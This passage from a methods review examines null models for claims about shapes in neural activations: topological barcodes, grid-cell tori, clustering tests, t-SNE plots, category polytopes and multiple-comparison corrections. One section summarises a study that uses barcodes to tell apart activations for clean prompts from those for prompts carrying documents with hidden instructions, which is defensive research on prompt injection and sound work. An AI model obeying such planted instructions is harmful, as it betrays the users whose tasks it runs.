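where *A* is 1 for the Vietoris–Rips construction and ½ for growing balls, and *B* shifts the average of ℓ over all loops to −0.577. They conjecture that noise loops then follow a single known distribution, whatever process generated the points, which gives

*p* = exp(−exp(ℓ)).

For Vietoris–Rips barcodes, this simplifies to *p* = exp(−0.56 × log(death/birth)/*G*), where *G* is the geometric mean of log(death/birth) over all the loops. With 238 loops and a Bonferroni correction at 5%, a loop is significant if its log(death/birth) is at least about 15 times *G*. If a typical noise loop has a death/birth ratio of 1.05, a loop needs a ratio of about 2.1 to be significant.

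The distribution is a conjecture supported by simulations and data, and *A Null Model for Mapper Subtype Claims* (2026) still describes it as one. It fitted points from many surfaces and probability distributions, random walks, a chaotic system, patches of photographs, speech, and the sentences of a book, each represented as a vector of 384 numbers. It does not fit points that are spaced too evenly, such as a slightly disturbed grid.

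Two of the tests are close to the weekday problem. In a preliminary version of *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams*, Bobrowski and Skraba (2022) cut a strip out of a ring-shaped region of outer radius 1, so it no longer closed, and drew 1,000 points from what was left. The barcode usually still had one long bar. Their test reliably rejected this false loop once the cut was about 0.15 wide, but often accepted it when the cut was very narrow. In the photographs, earlier work had found five loops. The test detected one of them only some of the time, because part of that loop was sparsely filled and the loop was therefore born late. A ring of weekdays with empty arcs would also be born late, so the test could miss it.

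The test also needs many noise loops to estimate *G*. The seven averages have only one loop, so *G* equals that loop's own value and *p* is 0.57 whatever the data. The 114 loops from the template design are all alike, so each would also get 0.57. That result is reasonable for them, but other designs may produce loops of unequal length, and we shouldn't expect a theory of random points to apply to a planned grid of prompts.

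### Time shifts and the grid-cell torus

Neuroscientists usually build the null from their own recordings. The best-known example involves grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal is at any of several places arranged in a hexagonal pattern. Cells in the same module have the same spacing but fire at different positions. Theory predicts that their joint activity lies on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, because the pattern repeats in two directions. A torus is one connected piece with two independent loops and one enclosed cavity.

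Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded six modules of 65 to 149 cells in rats looking for food. Each moment is a point with one coordinate per cell. They kept the 15,000 most active moments, reduced them to six principal components, thinned them to 1,200 points and computed a barcode for each module. All six barcodes had the four long bars of a torus.

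For the null, Gardner and colleagues shifted each cell's record in time by its own random amount, with the end wrapping around to the beginning. The shifts destroy the coordination between cells but preserve each cell's firing rate, bursts and rhythms, so these cannot explain a difference from the real data. They repeated the preprocessing and the barcode for 1,000 sets of shifts and used the longest bar from all of them as the threshold, separately for pieces, loops and cavities. Using the longest bar accounts for the many chances each barcode has to contain a long one. An alternative, the largest-gap rule, sorts the bars by length and counts those above the largest gap as real. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* uses this rule on simulated grid cells, where the answer is known. However, the rule can count bars as real even in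 pure noise, because noise also produces a largest gap.

The real bars exceeded the threshold in every module. Gardner and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic, and it has two weaknesses. They chose six components partly because the torus was clearest there, although they also give a theoretical reason, and they did not repeat this choice for the shifted data. More importantly, any strong coordination between cells might produce bars above the threshold, whether or not it has the form of a torus.

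The case for the torus is convincing because it rests on more than the barcode. Individual cells each fired at one spot on the fitted torus, and those spots stayed nearly the same when the rat moved to a different track. During sleep, when there was no position to follow, the torus reappeared in five modules in one stage and four in another. The shifts could not have shown whether the torus came from the rat's surroundings, since they also break the link between cells that respond to the same place. However, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) later found in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology* that neural oscillations play a key role in the torus, while moving spikes by about 100 milliseconds has little effect on it.

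In language models, separate prompts have no order in time, so the equivalent control shuffles each dimension of the activations independently across prompts. This removes all correlation between dimensions, so almost any real activations will differ from the shuffled ones. The result also depends on the choice of axes, and the axes of the residual stream are not natural units as cells are. A stricter control shuffles the coordinates along the principal components. These are already uncorrelated, so shuffling them keeps the covariance and removes only the higher-order dependence that distinguishes a ring from a cloud.

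### A screen of 141 hypotheses

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports contradictory results from testing one model against several increasingly strict nulls. The model, scGPT, is a 12-layer transformer trained on measurements of which genes are active in single cells. Kendiukhov averaged its activations over cells to get one vector per gene in each layer, for lung tissue, immune tissue and a second lung dataset. Many of the hypotheses were about whether distances between gene vectors predict which genes regulate which.

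| Null | What it randomises | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Feature shuffle | Each dimension separately, across genes | The values in each dimension |
| Label permutation | Which pairs of genes count as regulatory | The number of such pairs, and all distances |
| Degree-preserving rewiring | Which genes are neighbours | Each gene's number of neighbours |
| Coexpression-matched permutation | Regulatory labels, among pairs that are about equally coexpressed and connected | The tendency of genes active together to lie close together |

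At the top of the ladder, the result had to exceed the highest 95th percentile of any null family.

The choice of null strongly affected the results. One distance measure improved the prediction of regulatory pairs by 0.017, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Against the coexpression-matched null, the gain shrank to 0.008 and was no longer statistically significant in two of the three tissues. A curvature-based measure gained 0.079 and was positive in all 24 tests, but it failed against the stricter nulls in all six combinations of tissue and data split.

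Kendiukhov tested for loops by adding up the lengths of all loop bars among 350 genes in 20 principal components. This total was significant against feature shuffles in 11 of 12 layers for lung tissue and in all 12 for the other two datasets, but it was not significant against rewiring in any of 24 tests.

The positive result is weaker than the number of layers suggests. Each layer adds to the vector from the layer before, so the 12 tests largely repeat one another. With 20 shuffles, no p-value can fall below 1/21, or 0.048, yet the strongest lung layer has *p* = 0.006. This figure may come from combining three random seeds by Fisher's method, which would give 0.0056 if each seed had a p-value of 1/21. But Fisher's method assumes independent tests, and the seeds all sample genes from the same model.

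The statistic is also hard to interpret. Many short loops can raise the total over all bars even when there is no long loop, as in the Gaussian cloud. The total also grows with the size of the cloud. If the shuffle comes before PCA, the first 20 components of the shuffled data hold much less of the variance, so the cloud is smaller and its bars are shorter, whatever its shape. Kendiukhov suggests that the loops may reflect feedback between genes, but a total doesn't identify specific loops or genes.

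### Whether a rewired graph is a fair null

The rewiring null starts from a graph that links each gene to its nearest neighbours, typically 12, and swaps links at random without changing how many each gene has. Kendiukhov concludes from the 0 of 24 result that the loops depend on which genes are neighbours and are not a deeper property of the geometry. But rewiring may itself create loops, and counting them shows how many.

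Suppose each of 350 genes has exactly 12 links, for 2,100 links in total. A connected graph of this size has 2,100 − 350 + 1 = 1,751 independent cycles, both before and after rewiring. Rewiring changes the number of triangles available to fill them. In a cloud of points, two neighbours of the same gene are often linked to each other. If half of such pairs are linked, the graph has 3,850 triangles, enough to fill every cycle. A random graph with the same number of links per gene has only about 220. Each triangle can fill at most one independent cycle, so more than 1,500 cycles stay open.

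Unlike the feature shuffle, which is too easy to beat, the rewired-graph null may be impossible to beat. A single ring of genes would add one loop to a cloud that has few, while the null has over 1,500. If the analysis fills triangles in the graph in this way, 0 of 24 is the expected result whether or not the model has a ring. The rewired graph is not the neighbour graph of any ordinary cloud of points, because in such a cloud, points close to the same point tend to be close to each other.

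Point clouds, such as the Gaussian noise with matched covariance described earlier, would be better nulls. A null made of points along an open curve would test whether the supposed loop closes.

### What an adaptive search can establish

About 40 of the 141 hypotheses were positive in direction, about 27 passed their primary null, and fewer than 15 passed the audit against the maximum over null families. The average margin in that audit was −0.005, with 0.012 for immune tissue and −0.008 and −0.023 for the two lung datasets. Passing this kind of audit is strong evidence if every null in it is fair, but failing is ambiguous because a single unfair family can make a real effect fail.

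A language model, OpenAI's Codex 5.3, ran the whole search over 52 rounds. One part wrote and ran the experiments, and another read all the results so far and proposed two to four new hypotheses per round. Each round built on what had worked in the same three datasets, so the usual estimate of false positives doesn't apply. That estimate, about seven passes for 141 false hypotheses each tested once at the 5% level, assumes the hypotheses were fixed in advance. From the 70th hypothesis on, nearly every proposal was an attempt to improve on one earlier success. The tests kept genes used for fitting apart from genes used for scoring, which prevents one kind of leak, but the proposals still depended on the scores.

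The survivors are therefore good candidates for a test on new data. The second lung dataset comes closest to such a test, since it played no part in tuning, and it had the worst margin in the audit. Immune genes are also better studied, so the reference lists of regulatory pairs may simply be more complete for them. Unlike most human searches, this one recorded all its failures, so a reader can see that roughly one idea in ten held up. Published work on rings seldom reports how many shapes researchers looked for and did not find.

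*Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* automates the search for rings in GPT-2. It sorts sparse autoencoder elements into 1,000 groups, as Engels and colleagues did, and scores each group by how far its longest loop stands out from its other loops. The five best groups by one version of the score each had *p* = 0.005, but about five of 1,000 groups would have a *p*-value that low by chance. One of the five responded mostly to the openings of texts, many beginning with the letter E. The search did not find the weekday ring, possibly because it used a different autoencoder and only a million tokens.

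### Comparing two sets of activations

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) uses barcodes to compare activations for clean prompts with those for poisoned prompts, which contain a document with hidden instructions for the model. It doesn't claim that any particular loop means something. In six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, poisoned prompts mostly gave fewer loops, which appeared later and lasted longer. However, two models reversed part of this pattern in a late layer, and the largest had no consistent trend in the number of loops.

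The null for such a claim is that the two kinds of prompt are interchangeable. A classifier using barcode summaries told them apart perfectly, and Fay and colleagues compared it with linear classifiers, which scored between 87% and 100% on the raw activations. The linear classifiers had the harder task, because they had to classify one activation at a time, while each barcode summarised 4,096. A difference of a tenth of a standard deviation is very hard to detect in one activation, but in an average of 4,096 activations it is 6.4 times the standard deviation of that average.

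The samples also overlapped. Each kind of prompt had 64 clouds of 4,096 activations, drawn from a test set of about 62,000 examples. An average example therefore appeared in about eight clouds, and clouds in the training and test sets shared activations. Malhotra and colleagues, who adopted the same 41 summaries, found that treating overlapping samples as independent greatly inflates significance, and they averaged over the samples before running any significance tests.

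It is also unclear how much of the difference concerns loops. The most informative summary was the average death of the bars for separate pieces, which measures how far apart the points are, so a cloud would score higher merely by being more spread out. Comparing two Gaussian clouds, each with the covariance of one kind of prompt, would show how much of the pattern can come from spread alone.

Fay and colleagues used tighter controls in a second analysis, which follows single neurons from one layer to the next. For each prompt, they plotted every neuron's value in one layer against its value in the next and added up the lengths of the loop bars. Clean and poisoned prompts differed even after the values were rescaled to the same mean and variance, so a change of scale alone can't explain the difference. The difference disappeared when they randomly re-paired the neurons of the two layers.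 Re-pairing keeps all the values in each layer, so the difference must lie in how individual neurons change between layers. When ten layers separated the two sets of values, real and random pairings gave largely overlapping results.

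## Testing for clusters

A clustering algorithm returns groups whether or not the data contain any. K-means, a common one, places *k* centres to minimise the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. With *k* set to 7, it divides an even cloud into seven pieces just as it divides seven tight clumps. Anyone who calls the pieces clusters is claiming that the data have dense regions with relatively empty space between them, and that one continuous cloud would not give the same result. For representations of weekdays, the difference between clusters and a continuous cloud determines whether there is anything to interpret between Monday and Tuesday.

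### Groups tested on the data that formed them

Suppose 100 activations, measured along one direction, come from a single normal distribution with standard deviation 1. K-means with two centres splits them near the middle, and the averages of the two halves are about 1.60 apart. In an ordinary test, the standard error of this difference is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. The averages therefore differ by about eight standard errors, with a p-value near 10⁻¹⁵, even though all the activations come from one distribution.

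The test fails because it assumes groups fixed beforehand, and here the algorithm chose them to be far apart. Gao, Bien and Witten's *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2020) demonstrated the problem on 2,000 simulated datasets without any clusters. It also showed that fresh data do not solve the problem. In the example, a researcher could draw 100 new points and assign each to the nearer of the two old centres. The low values would go to one group and the high values to the other, so the new averages would again be about 1.60 apart.

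Their solution, selective inference, takes the choice of groups into account. It asks how often the averages would be at least as far apart as observed, among datasets in which the algorithm returns these same two groups:

*p* = P(*D* ≥ *d* | the algorithm returns these groups)

Here *d* is the observed distance and *D* is the distance when the true averages are equal. To make this computable, Gao and colleagues hold everything else about the data fixed, which loses some power. They slide the two groups together or apart along the line between their averages and work out at which distances the algorithm would still find the same groups. In one of their examples, the averages are 4 apart and the algorithm finds the same groups at any distance from 2.8 upwards. The p-value is then P(*D* ≥ 4)/P(*D* ≥ 2.8).

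In the example with 100 points, neighbours near the middle are about 0.025 apart. Pushing the halves together by more than that makes them overlap, and k-means would then split the points differently. K-means therefore returns the same groups only when the distance is above about 1.57. The p-value is P(*D* ≥ 1.596)/P(*D* ≥ 1.571), or about 0.37, so the test no longer makes a false discovery.

A small selective p-value still doesn't establish clusters. The null hypothesis is that the two groups have the same true average, which is false for any two arcs of an evenly filled ring. The method also assumes that observations are independent and that the noise has a known size and is equal in every direction. Activations from templated prompts satisfy neither assumption. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) addresses the assumption about noise.

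An ordinary test is enough when the groups don't come from the data being tested. For example, the prompts determine which activations belong to Monday and which to Tuesday, so an ordinary test can compare the two. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped sparse autoencoder elements by how often they are active together, then tested whether elements in the same group also lie close together in space. They did, far more than random geometry would predict. The grouping did not guarantee this result, because it was based on co-activation rather than position.

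### The gap statistic and the single-Gaussian null

A researcher can also compare the whole clustering with what the algorithm returns on a null model. Let *W*ₖ be the within-cluster dispersion, the total squared distance from the points to their cluster centres. As Tibshirani and Walther (2005) note, it tends to fall as *k* increases, and people often look for an "elbow" where the fall levels off. The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, introduced, replaces that judgement with a comparison:

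Gap(*k*) = (average of log *W*ₖ over null datasets) − (log *W*ₖ for the real data)

The chosen *k* is the smallest for which Gap(*k*) ≥ Gap(*k*+1) − *s*, where *s* allows for the randomness of the null datasets. The table shows the results of using k-means to split three large one-dimensional datasets into two clusters each.

| Data | Dispersion left after the split | Fall in log *W* |
|---|---|---|
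| Even spread along a line | 25% | 1.39 |
| One normal distribution | 36% | 1.01 |
| Two clusters at −1 and 1, each with standard deviation 0.3 | 8% | 2.49 |

With the even spread as the null, splitting the normal data changes the gap by 1.01 − 1.39 = −0.37, so the rule keeps one cluster. For the third dataset, the change is +1.11, so the rule moves on to two. With a single normal distribution as the null, the change for the third dataset rises to +1.48. But the change for the even spread is now +0.37, so it can also look like two clusters, although no empty space divides its points. Beating a single-normal null therefore shows that the data are not one normal cloud, but it does not show that they form clusters.

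The null should also match the covariance of the activations. The Gaussian option in the *Gap* software package matches the mean and variance of each feature separately. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, a single normal cloud is long and thin, and splitting it in two removes 60% of the dispersion. Splitting the uncorrelated null removes only 32%, so the single cloud looks like two clusters. The normal baseline described earlier for rings avoids this error because it has the full covariance of the activations.

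For weekdays, even that null is too easy to reject. If points spread evenly around a ring are cut into seven equal arcs, 6.5% of their dispersion remains within the arcs. If the points instead form seven clusters at the corners of a heptagon, typically 0.23 radii from their cluster's centre (about the scatter Gupta and colleagues measured), 5.0% remains within the clusters. Dispersion therefore hardly separates the two cases. A better test uses the evenly filled ring as the null and counts how many activations fall between neighbouring days.

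### What t-SNE and UMAP plots can support

Many claims about clusters begin with a plot made by t-SNE or UMAP. These methods place points on a page so that close neighbours in the original space tend to stay close, and they stretch or shrink other distances to do so. Biologists use them to look for cell types in gene activity data, but disagree about how far to trust them.

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after reducing the data to two dimensions. The Jaccard distance between the two sets (0 if they are identical, 1 if they share nothing) averaged more than 0.7. At 0.7, fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours are the same. The apparent clusters also depended heavily on how many neighbours the user set the method to use. At some settings, UMAP broke a continuous sheet that had been rolled up in three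 dimensions into separate islands.

Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant, to show how little t-SNE and UMAP plots prove. By their measures, the elephant preserved the distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced those scores but objected that they measure only distances. In t-SNE and UMAP plots, a cell's neighbours predicted its type with over 90% accuracy, compared with under 62% for the elephant and for PCA. The exact neighbours mostly changed, but the new ones usually belonged to the same type. Many type labels had come from clustering, so Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

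t-SNE plots can suggest groups, and in theory t-SNE will show well-separated round clusters if the data contain them. But a plot can also show clusters that the data don't contain. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) includes a dataset whose points are all nearly the same distance apart, yet t-SNE draws two distinct clusters. In another example, t-SNE turns two obvious clusters and a single badly placed point into one shapeless blob.

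Distances between islands in a plot are no more reliable. At most three points can be equally far apart on a page, so a plot of seven equidistant weekday averages must show some pairs as closer than others. Both sides of the dispute agree that researchers should check any pattern in the original space. Finding the same clusters with a clustering algorithm isn't enough, because common software builds the clusters and the plot from the same table of neighbours.

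### Categories as polytopes

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) made a more ambitious claim about how categories are arranged. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, they argued that categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided solid in any number of dimensions. They also argued that hierarchies are orthogonal, meaning that the vector from "animal" to "mammal" is at right angles to the vector for "animal". The simplest polytope is a simplex, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron, which is regular if all its corners are equally far apart.

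Park and colleagues studied unembedding vectors, which are weights rather than activations. The model has one for each token, and scores that token as the next one by taking the vector's inner product with the final activation. Gemma 2B has 256,000 of these vectors, each with 2,048 dimensions. Park and colleagues whitened the vectors, which removes the mean and makes the variance equal in every direction, and then estimated a vector for each category in WordNet, a database that sorts words into a hierarchy of meanings.

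Random categories would look much the same. Suppose each token's vector consists of *d* independent standard normal numbers, and a category's vector is the average of *N* tokens chosen at random. (Park and colleagues use a different estimator, but describe the result as similar to the average.) The squared length of a category's vector is then close to *d*/*N*. The cosine between two categories is zero, give or take 1/√*d*. With *d* = 2,048 and *N* = 100:

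- every category vector has a length of about 4.5
- any two are at right angles, to within a degree or two
- all the distances between them are 6.4, give or take 0.1.

Vectors of equal length at right angles to each other form a regular simplex, so the averages of five meaningless categories form a nearly perfect one. The words in each category also cluster around its corner. On a scale where a category's average is at 1, its own words fall around 1 and all other words around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.22 in both cases. This happens because each word contributed to its own category's average. A new word assigned to the category would fall around 0 because it did not contribute to that average.

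*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a critique published online, tried this on the real vectors with five made-up categories, each containing about 100 unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". These categories also formed simplices, and their plots showed the same apparent orthogonality as those for the animals. A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found both patterns in an untrained unembedding matrix. But a simplex can also be learned, so the shape alone doesn't show which explanation applies. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) recounts that training moves a classification network's categories towards the corners of a simplex.

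The critique also objected that joy and sadness looked orthogonal, when as opposites they should point in opposite directions. Park replied that the plot was made without estimating a vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated, the cosine between them was 0.22, and the cosine between the sadness vector and the difference of the two vectors was 0.68. The second cosine is far from zero, so the orthogonality claimed for hierarchies does not hold for every pair of concepts. But Park conceded that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the next version of the paper added several.

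### What the shuffled controls ruled out

In one control, Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent with a random category. The cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent vector moved far from zero, which they took as evidence that high dimensions alone do not explain their result. But subtracting an unrelated vector gives a difference that points partly away from the vector subtracted. If the two vectors have equal length, the expected cosine is −1/√2, or about −0.71. The control rules out the simplest version of the objection, that any two vectors in a high-dimensional space are orthogonal, but it also replaces the parent with a category that no longer contains the child's words.

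The second control kept that containment. Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that a child category might become {dog, sandwich, running} and its parent the same three words plus {France, scientist, diamond}. The orthogonality survived. If the child's average *c* uses some of the *N* tokens in the parent's average *p*, and the tokens are nearly orthogonal with squared length *d*, then

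*c* · *p* = *d*/*N* = *p* · *p*

and so (*c* − *p*) · *p* = 0. Any nested sets of random vectors give a right angle. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes a similar argument with the letters a to f, where a, b and c are "bleggs" and a is a "lant". (The post adds the letters' vectors where it should average them, and with sums this particular relation fails.)

Park and colleagues then estimated each category from its own random 70% of tokens, so that the child's sample was no longer contained in the parent's. The cosine fell to around −0.2 with shuffled vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones. The sampling causes the drop. The product *c* · *p* is still *d*/*N* on average, but *p* · *p* rises to *d*/(0.7*N*), which gives a cosine of −0.24 if the child has half the parent's tokens and −0.19 if it has a third. The real vectors avoid this drop because words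 in the same category have something in common, so any 70% of them give nearly the same average. Held-out words confirm this, since they landed near 1 on their category's scale with the real vectors and near 0 with the shuffled ones.

These controls establish that WordNet categories have shared directions, but not that the hierarchy matters. If fish, furniture and sports had orthogonal shared directions of equal length, and we grouped equal numbers of words from each under a made-up parent, the parent's average would have the same inner product with each child's average as with itself. It would therefore again be at a right angle to the difference between the two, and sampling 70% of the words would not remove that right angle. A control for the hierarchy would keep the lowest categories intact and move them to random parents, much like exchanging whole classes of weekday labels.

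The similarity between siblings is better evidence, because the estimation method does not force it. Mammal and bird have similar vectors in the real data, but after shuffling, siblings are nearly orthogonal and only pairs in which one category contains the other remain similar. In the steering experiment, adding the plant-to-animal vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average and changed the log-odds between mammals and reptiles by only −0.06. At the final layer, however, the change in log-odds equals an inner product between the added vector and the unembedding vectors, whatever the prompt, so the steering result measures the same geometry again and adds less evidence than it appears to.

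Word co-occurrence offers an explanation for the hierarchy, as it did for the ring of months. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, found that words closer together in WordNet occur together more often, with an approximately exponential decline. They proved that this decline alone is enough to make the leading components of word embeddings separate broad branches first, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. Gemma's unembedding vectors matched this prediction much better than shuffled labels did. Embeddings built from the fitted decline, without a language model, also reproduced Park and colleagues' near-orthogonality. So the hierarchy seems to be real, but the right angles are not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for it.

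### A clustering test with known answers

Researchers rarely know the true clusters, so they usually can't tell whether a clustering measure works. In an experiment at Goodfire, an interpretability company, Mayner avoided this problem by using small networks whose parameters show which parts work together (*Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*). Mayner clustered pieces of the networks' weights rather than their activations. The pieces come from parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weight matrices into pieces that are each the product of one column and one row, and then groups the pieces into mechanisms. Mayner kept the pieces fixed and varied only the similarity measure used to group them.

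The score was the adjusted Rand index, which compares two groupings of the same objects by counting pairs:

ARI = (*a* − *e*) / (*m* − *e*)

Here *a* is the number of pairs that are together in both groupings, *e* is the number expected by chance given the group sizes, and *m* is the number of pairs together in one grouping, averaged over the two groupings. The index is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for random groupings. For example, suppose eight objects truly form the groups ABCD and EFGH, and an algorithm returns ABCE and DFGH. Each grouping puts 12 of the 28 pairs together, so *m* = 12 and *e* = 12 × 12/28 = 5.14. Six pairs are together in both, so the index is (6 − 5.14)/(12 − 5.14) = 0.125, although six of the eight objects are in the right group.

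Mayner fixed ten measures in advance, including controls, and named Fisher cosine as the favourite. It treats two pieces as similar if changing them would affect the network's output in similar ways. The main alternative, coactivation, treats them as similar if they matter on the same inputs. The table gives average results for some of the measures over 20 networks, with the true number of groups supplied. The last column is the probability that a pair from the same mechanism scores higher than a pair from different mechanisms, so 0.5 is chance.

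| Measure | Adjusted Rand index | Pair score |
|---|---|---|
| Coactivation | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| K-FAC, which also uses gradients | 0.248 | 0.942 |
| Shuffled control | −0.001 | 0.501 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.012 | 0.422 |
| Hellinger distance | −0.014 | 0.711 |

The favoured measure did no better than the shuffled control. Under the plan, this counted as a refutation if coactivation reached a pair score of at least 0.60, which it easily did. One should check both columns because Hellinger distance, for example, distinguishes pairs fairly well but produces groups that are no better than chance.

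Coactivation may have had an advantage here, because the labels identify a mechanism by the feature it handles, and pieces that handle the same feature tend to matter on the same inputs. The ranking reversed on 27 artificial decompositions with planted groups, with 0.36 for Fisher cosine and about zero for coactivation, so a measure that recovers the right clusters in one setting can fail completely in another. Under the rule, Mayner did not count this as a win over a working baseline, because coactivation's pair score was below 0.60.

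The last planned test was on a language model with 67 million parameters, whose true groups are unknown. The plan required separate documents for forming and testing the clusters, but the dataset did not record which text came from which document. Mayner therefore gave no verdict on the original question and committed to a new protocol. It held out separate sequences of text for testing and measured how much the model's predictions worsened when only some of the clusters remained active. Predictions worsened more with clusters based on K-FAC or another gradient-based measure than with clusters based on coactivation.

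## Fixing labels, analyses and verdicts before looking

Before comparing similarity measures, Mayner named Fisher cosine as the favourite and wrote down what would refute that choice. Fisher cosine then performed no better than chance, which left little room for argument. Few claims about shapes in activations come with such a record. Without one, the reader sees one layer, one plane and one statistic, and cannot tell how many others the researcher tried.

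### The choices behind one picture

Anyone looking for a ring of weekdays has to make at least eight choices, and most of them have several defensible answers.

| Choice | Some defensible options |
|---|---|
| Concept | Days, months, hours, years |
| Labels | The day in the prompt, or the day that answers the question |
| Prompts | Templates, arithmetic questions, web text |
| Token position | The day's name, or the last token |
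| Layer | Any of 32 |
| Components | Any of the first 10, or any pair of them |
| Distance | Straight-line distance, or the angle between activations |
| Statistic | Length of the calendar tour, fit of a circle, longest loop |

Published studies differ in where they read activations and how they group them. Engels and colleagues read the activation at the day's name, David and Fomin read it at the last token of the prompt, and Wurgaft and colleagues grouped activations by the correct answer.

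Leaving even two choices open, the component and the layer, can produce many false positives. A researcher who tests each of the first 10 principal components in each of 32 layers for a relation to the calendar runs 320 tests. If no such relation exists, each test still has a 5% chance of coming out significant, so the researcher should expect 16 false positives. If the tests were independent, the chance of getting none would be 0.95³²⁰, or about one in 13 million. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a single chance result will often recur in several adjacent layers, which looks more convincing than scattered hits.

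Searching for a ring produces more false positives, because a ring needs a plane and each pair of components defines one. Ten components form 45 pairs, so 32 layers give 1,440 planes and, at a 5% threshold, 72 expected false positives. Choosing between two label schemes and two token positions as well raises the totals to 5,760 planes and 288 expected false positives.

The problem can arise even if the researcher doesn't run all these tests. Someone who looks at a few plots, sees something promising in layer 8 and runs a single test there has still chosen the test based on the data. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a study of such choices in analyses by AI agents, describes a 2022 experiment by Nate Breznau and colleagues in which independent teams analysed the same data. The choices the organisers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation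 in the teams' results.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much defensible choices affect interpretability results. The study looked for circuits, subsets of a network's connections that supposedly produce a behaviour, in this case GPT-2 small's ability to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale tried combinations of options for seven choices, including the metric, the size threshold and the wording of the prompts, and took every option from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers that contribute most to the behaviour.

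Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the work in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) placed it in late layers. Agreeing on the metric, the most influential choice, would reduce the disagreement only to 59.4%. Because large and small circuits are described differently, Mahale also compared circuits of equal size, looking only at their layers. Of these pairs, 27% disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same sizes. The method therefore finds something beyond chance, but two competent people could use it and contradict each other. The study covers one small model and one task, and it examines circuits rather than shapes, but a claim that a representation forms a ring depends on several of the same choices.

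### Comparing the best result with the best of an equal search

With 320 tests, a result needs an uncorrected p-value below 0.00016 to pass the Bonferroni correction, which requires at least 6,399 shuffles. A test of the order of seven days cannot pass, because its p-value cannot fall below 1/360.

A better remedy is to run an equally wide search on null data and compare the best results of the two searches. The procedure for the weekdays is as follows.

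1. Run the whole search with the real labels and keep the best score.
2. Shuffle the day names once, and use the same shuffled names in every layer and for every component.
3. Run the whole search again and keep its best score, wherever it occurs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, say, 999 times, and rank the real best score among the shuffled ones, as in any permutation test.

For a statistic that depends only on cyclic order, the smallest possible p-value is again 1/360. The test reaches it only if the calendar order's best score is higher than the best score that each of the other 359 orders achieves anywhere in the network.

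The gain over Bonferroni comes from the similarity between layers. Suppose every score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when the labels mean nothing. A single test is then significant at the 5% level above 1.64. The best of 320 unrelated scores averages about 2.9 and must exceed 3.60 to be significant. If the 32 layers were identical, there would be only 10 different tests and a threshold of 2.57 would be enough, but the Bonferroni threshold would still be about 3.6. Repeating the search with shuffled labels gives the right threshold without an estimate of how similar the layers are, because every repeat uses the real layers.

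*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) applied this remedy to the hypothesis that neural networks converge on a shared representation as they grow. To compare two networks, researchers often compute a similarity for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two 32-layer networks offer 1,024 pairs, so deeper networks can look more alike just because there are more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which inputs correspond in the two networks and recomputed the maximum each time, a method Westfall and Young developed for multiple testing in 1993. They also corrected for the width of the networks. After these corrections, similarity largely stopped growing with size on measures that compare all distances, but it still grew on one that compares only which inputs are nearest neighbours.

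The null has to repeat whatever rule the researcher uses to pick a result. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) looks for the layer at which information about pockets in proteins first appears, and requires five adjacent layers to exceed a threshold. Shuffling each layer separately would destroy the similarity between layers and make five in a row seem less likely by chance than it is, so the study applies each shuffle to all layers. It also treats each shuffled run in turn as real data, sets thresholds from the remaining runs, and counts how often the rule finds a false onset.

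Taking the maximum over layers can also hide a real result if chance levels differ between layers. Say layer 5 scores 0.30 where shuffled labels give about 0.10, and layer 20 scores 0.35 where shuffled labels also give 0.35. The real maximum and the typical shuffled maximum are both 0.35, so the comparison misses the clear result in layer 5. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found this problem in the comparison by Gröger and colleagues. One of the similarity measures has a chance level of √(*a* × *b*)/(*m* − 1), where *a* and *b* are the effective numbers of dimensions of the two layers and *m* is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is about 0.02 for two layers of 20 effective dimensions and about 0.20 for two layers of 200. In one family of language models, correcting the maximum changed the correlation between model size and similarity from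 0.68 to −0.85, although the correlation at fixed layers stayed positive.

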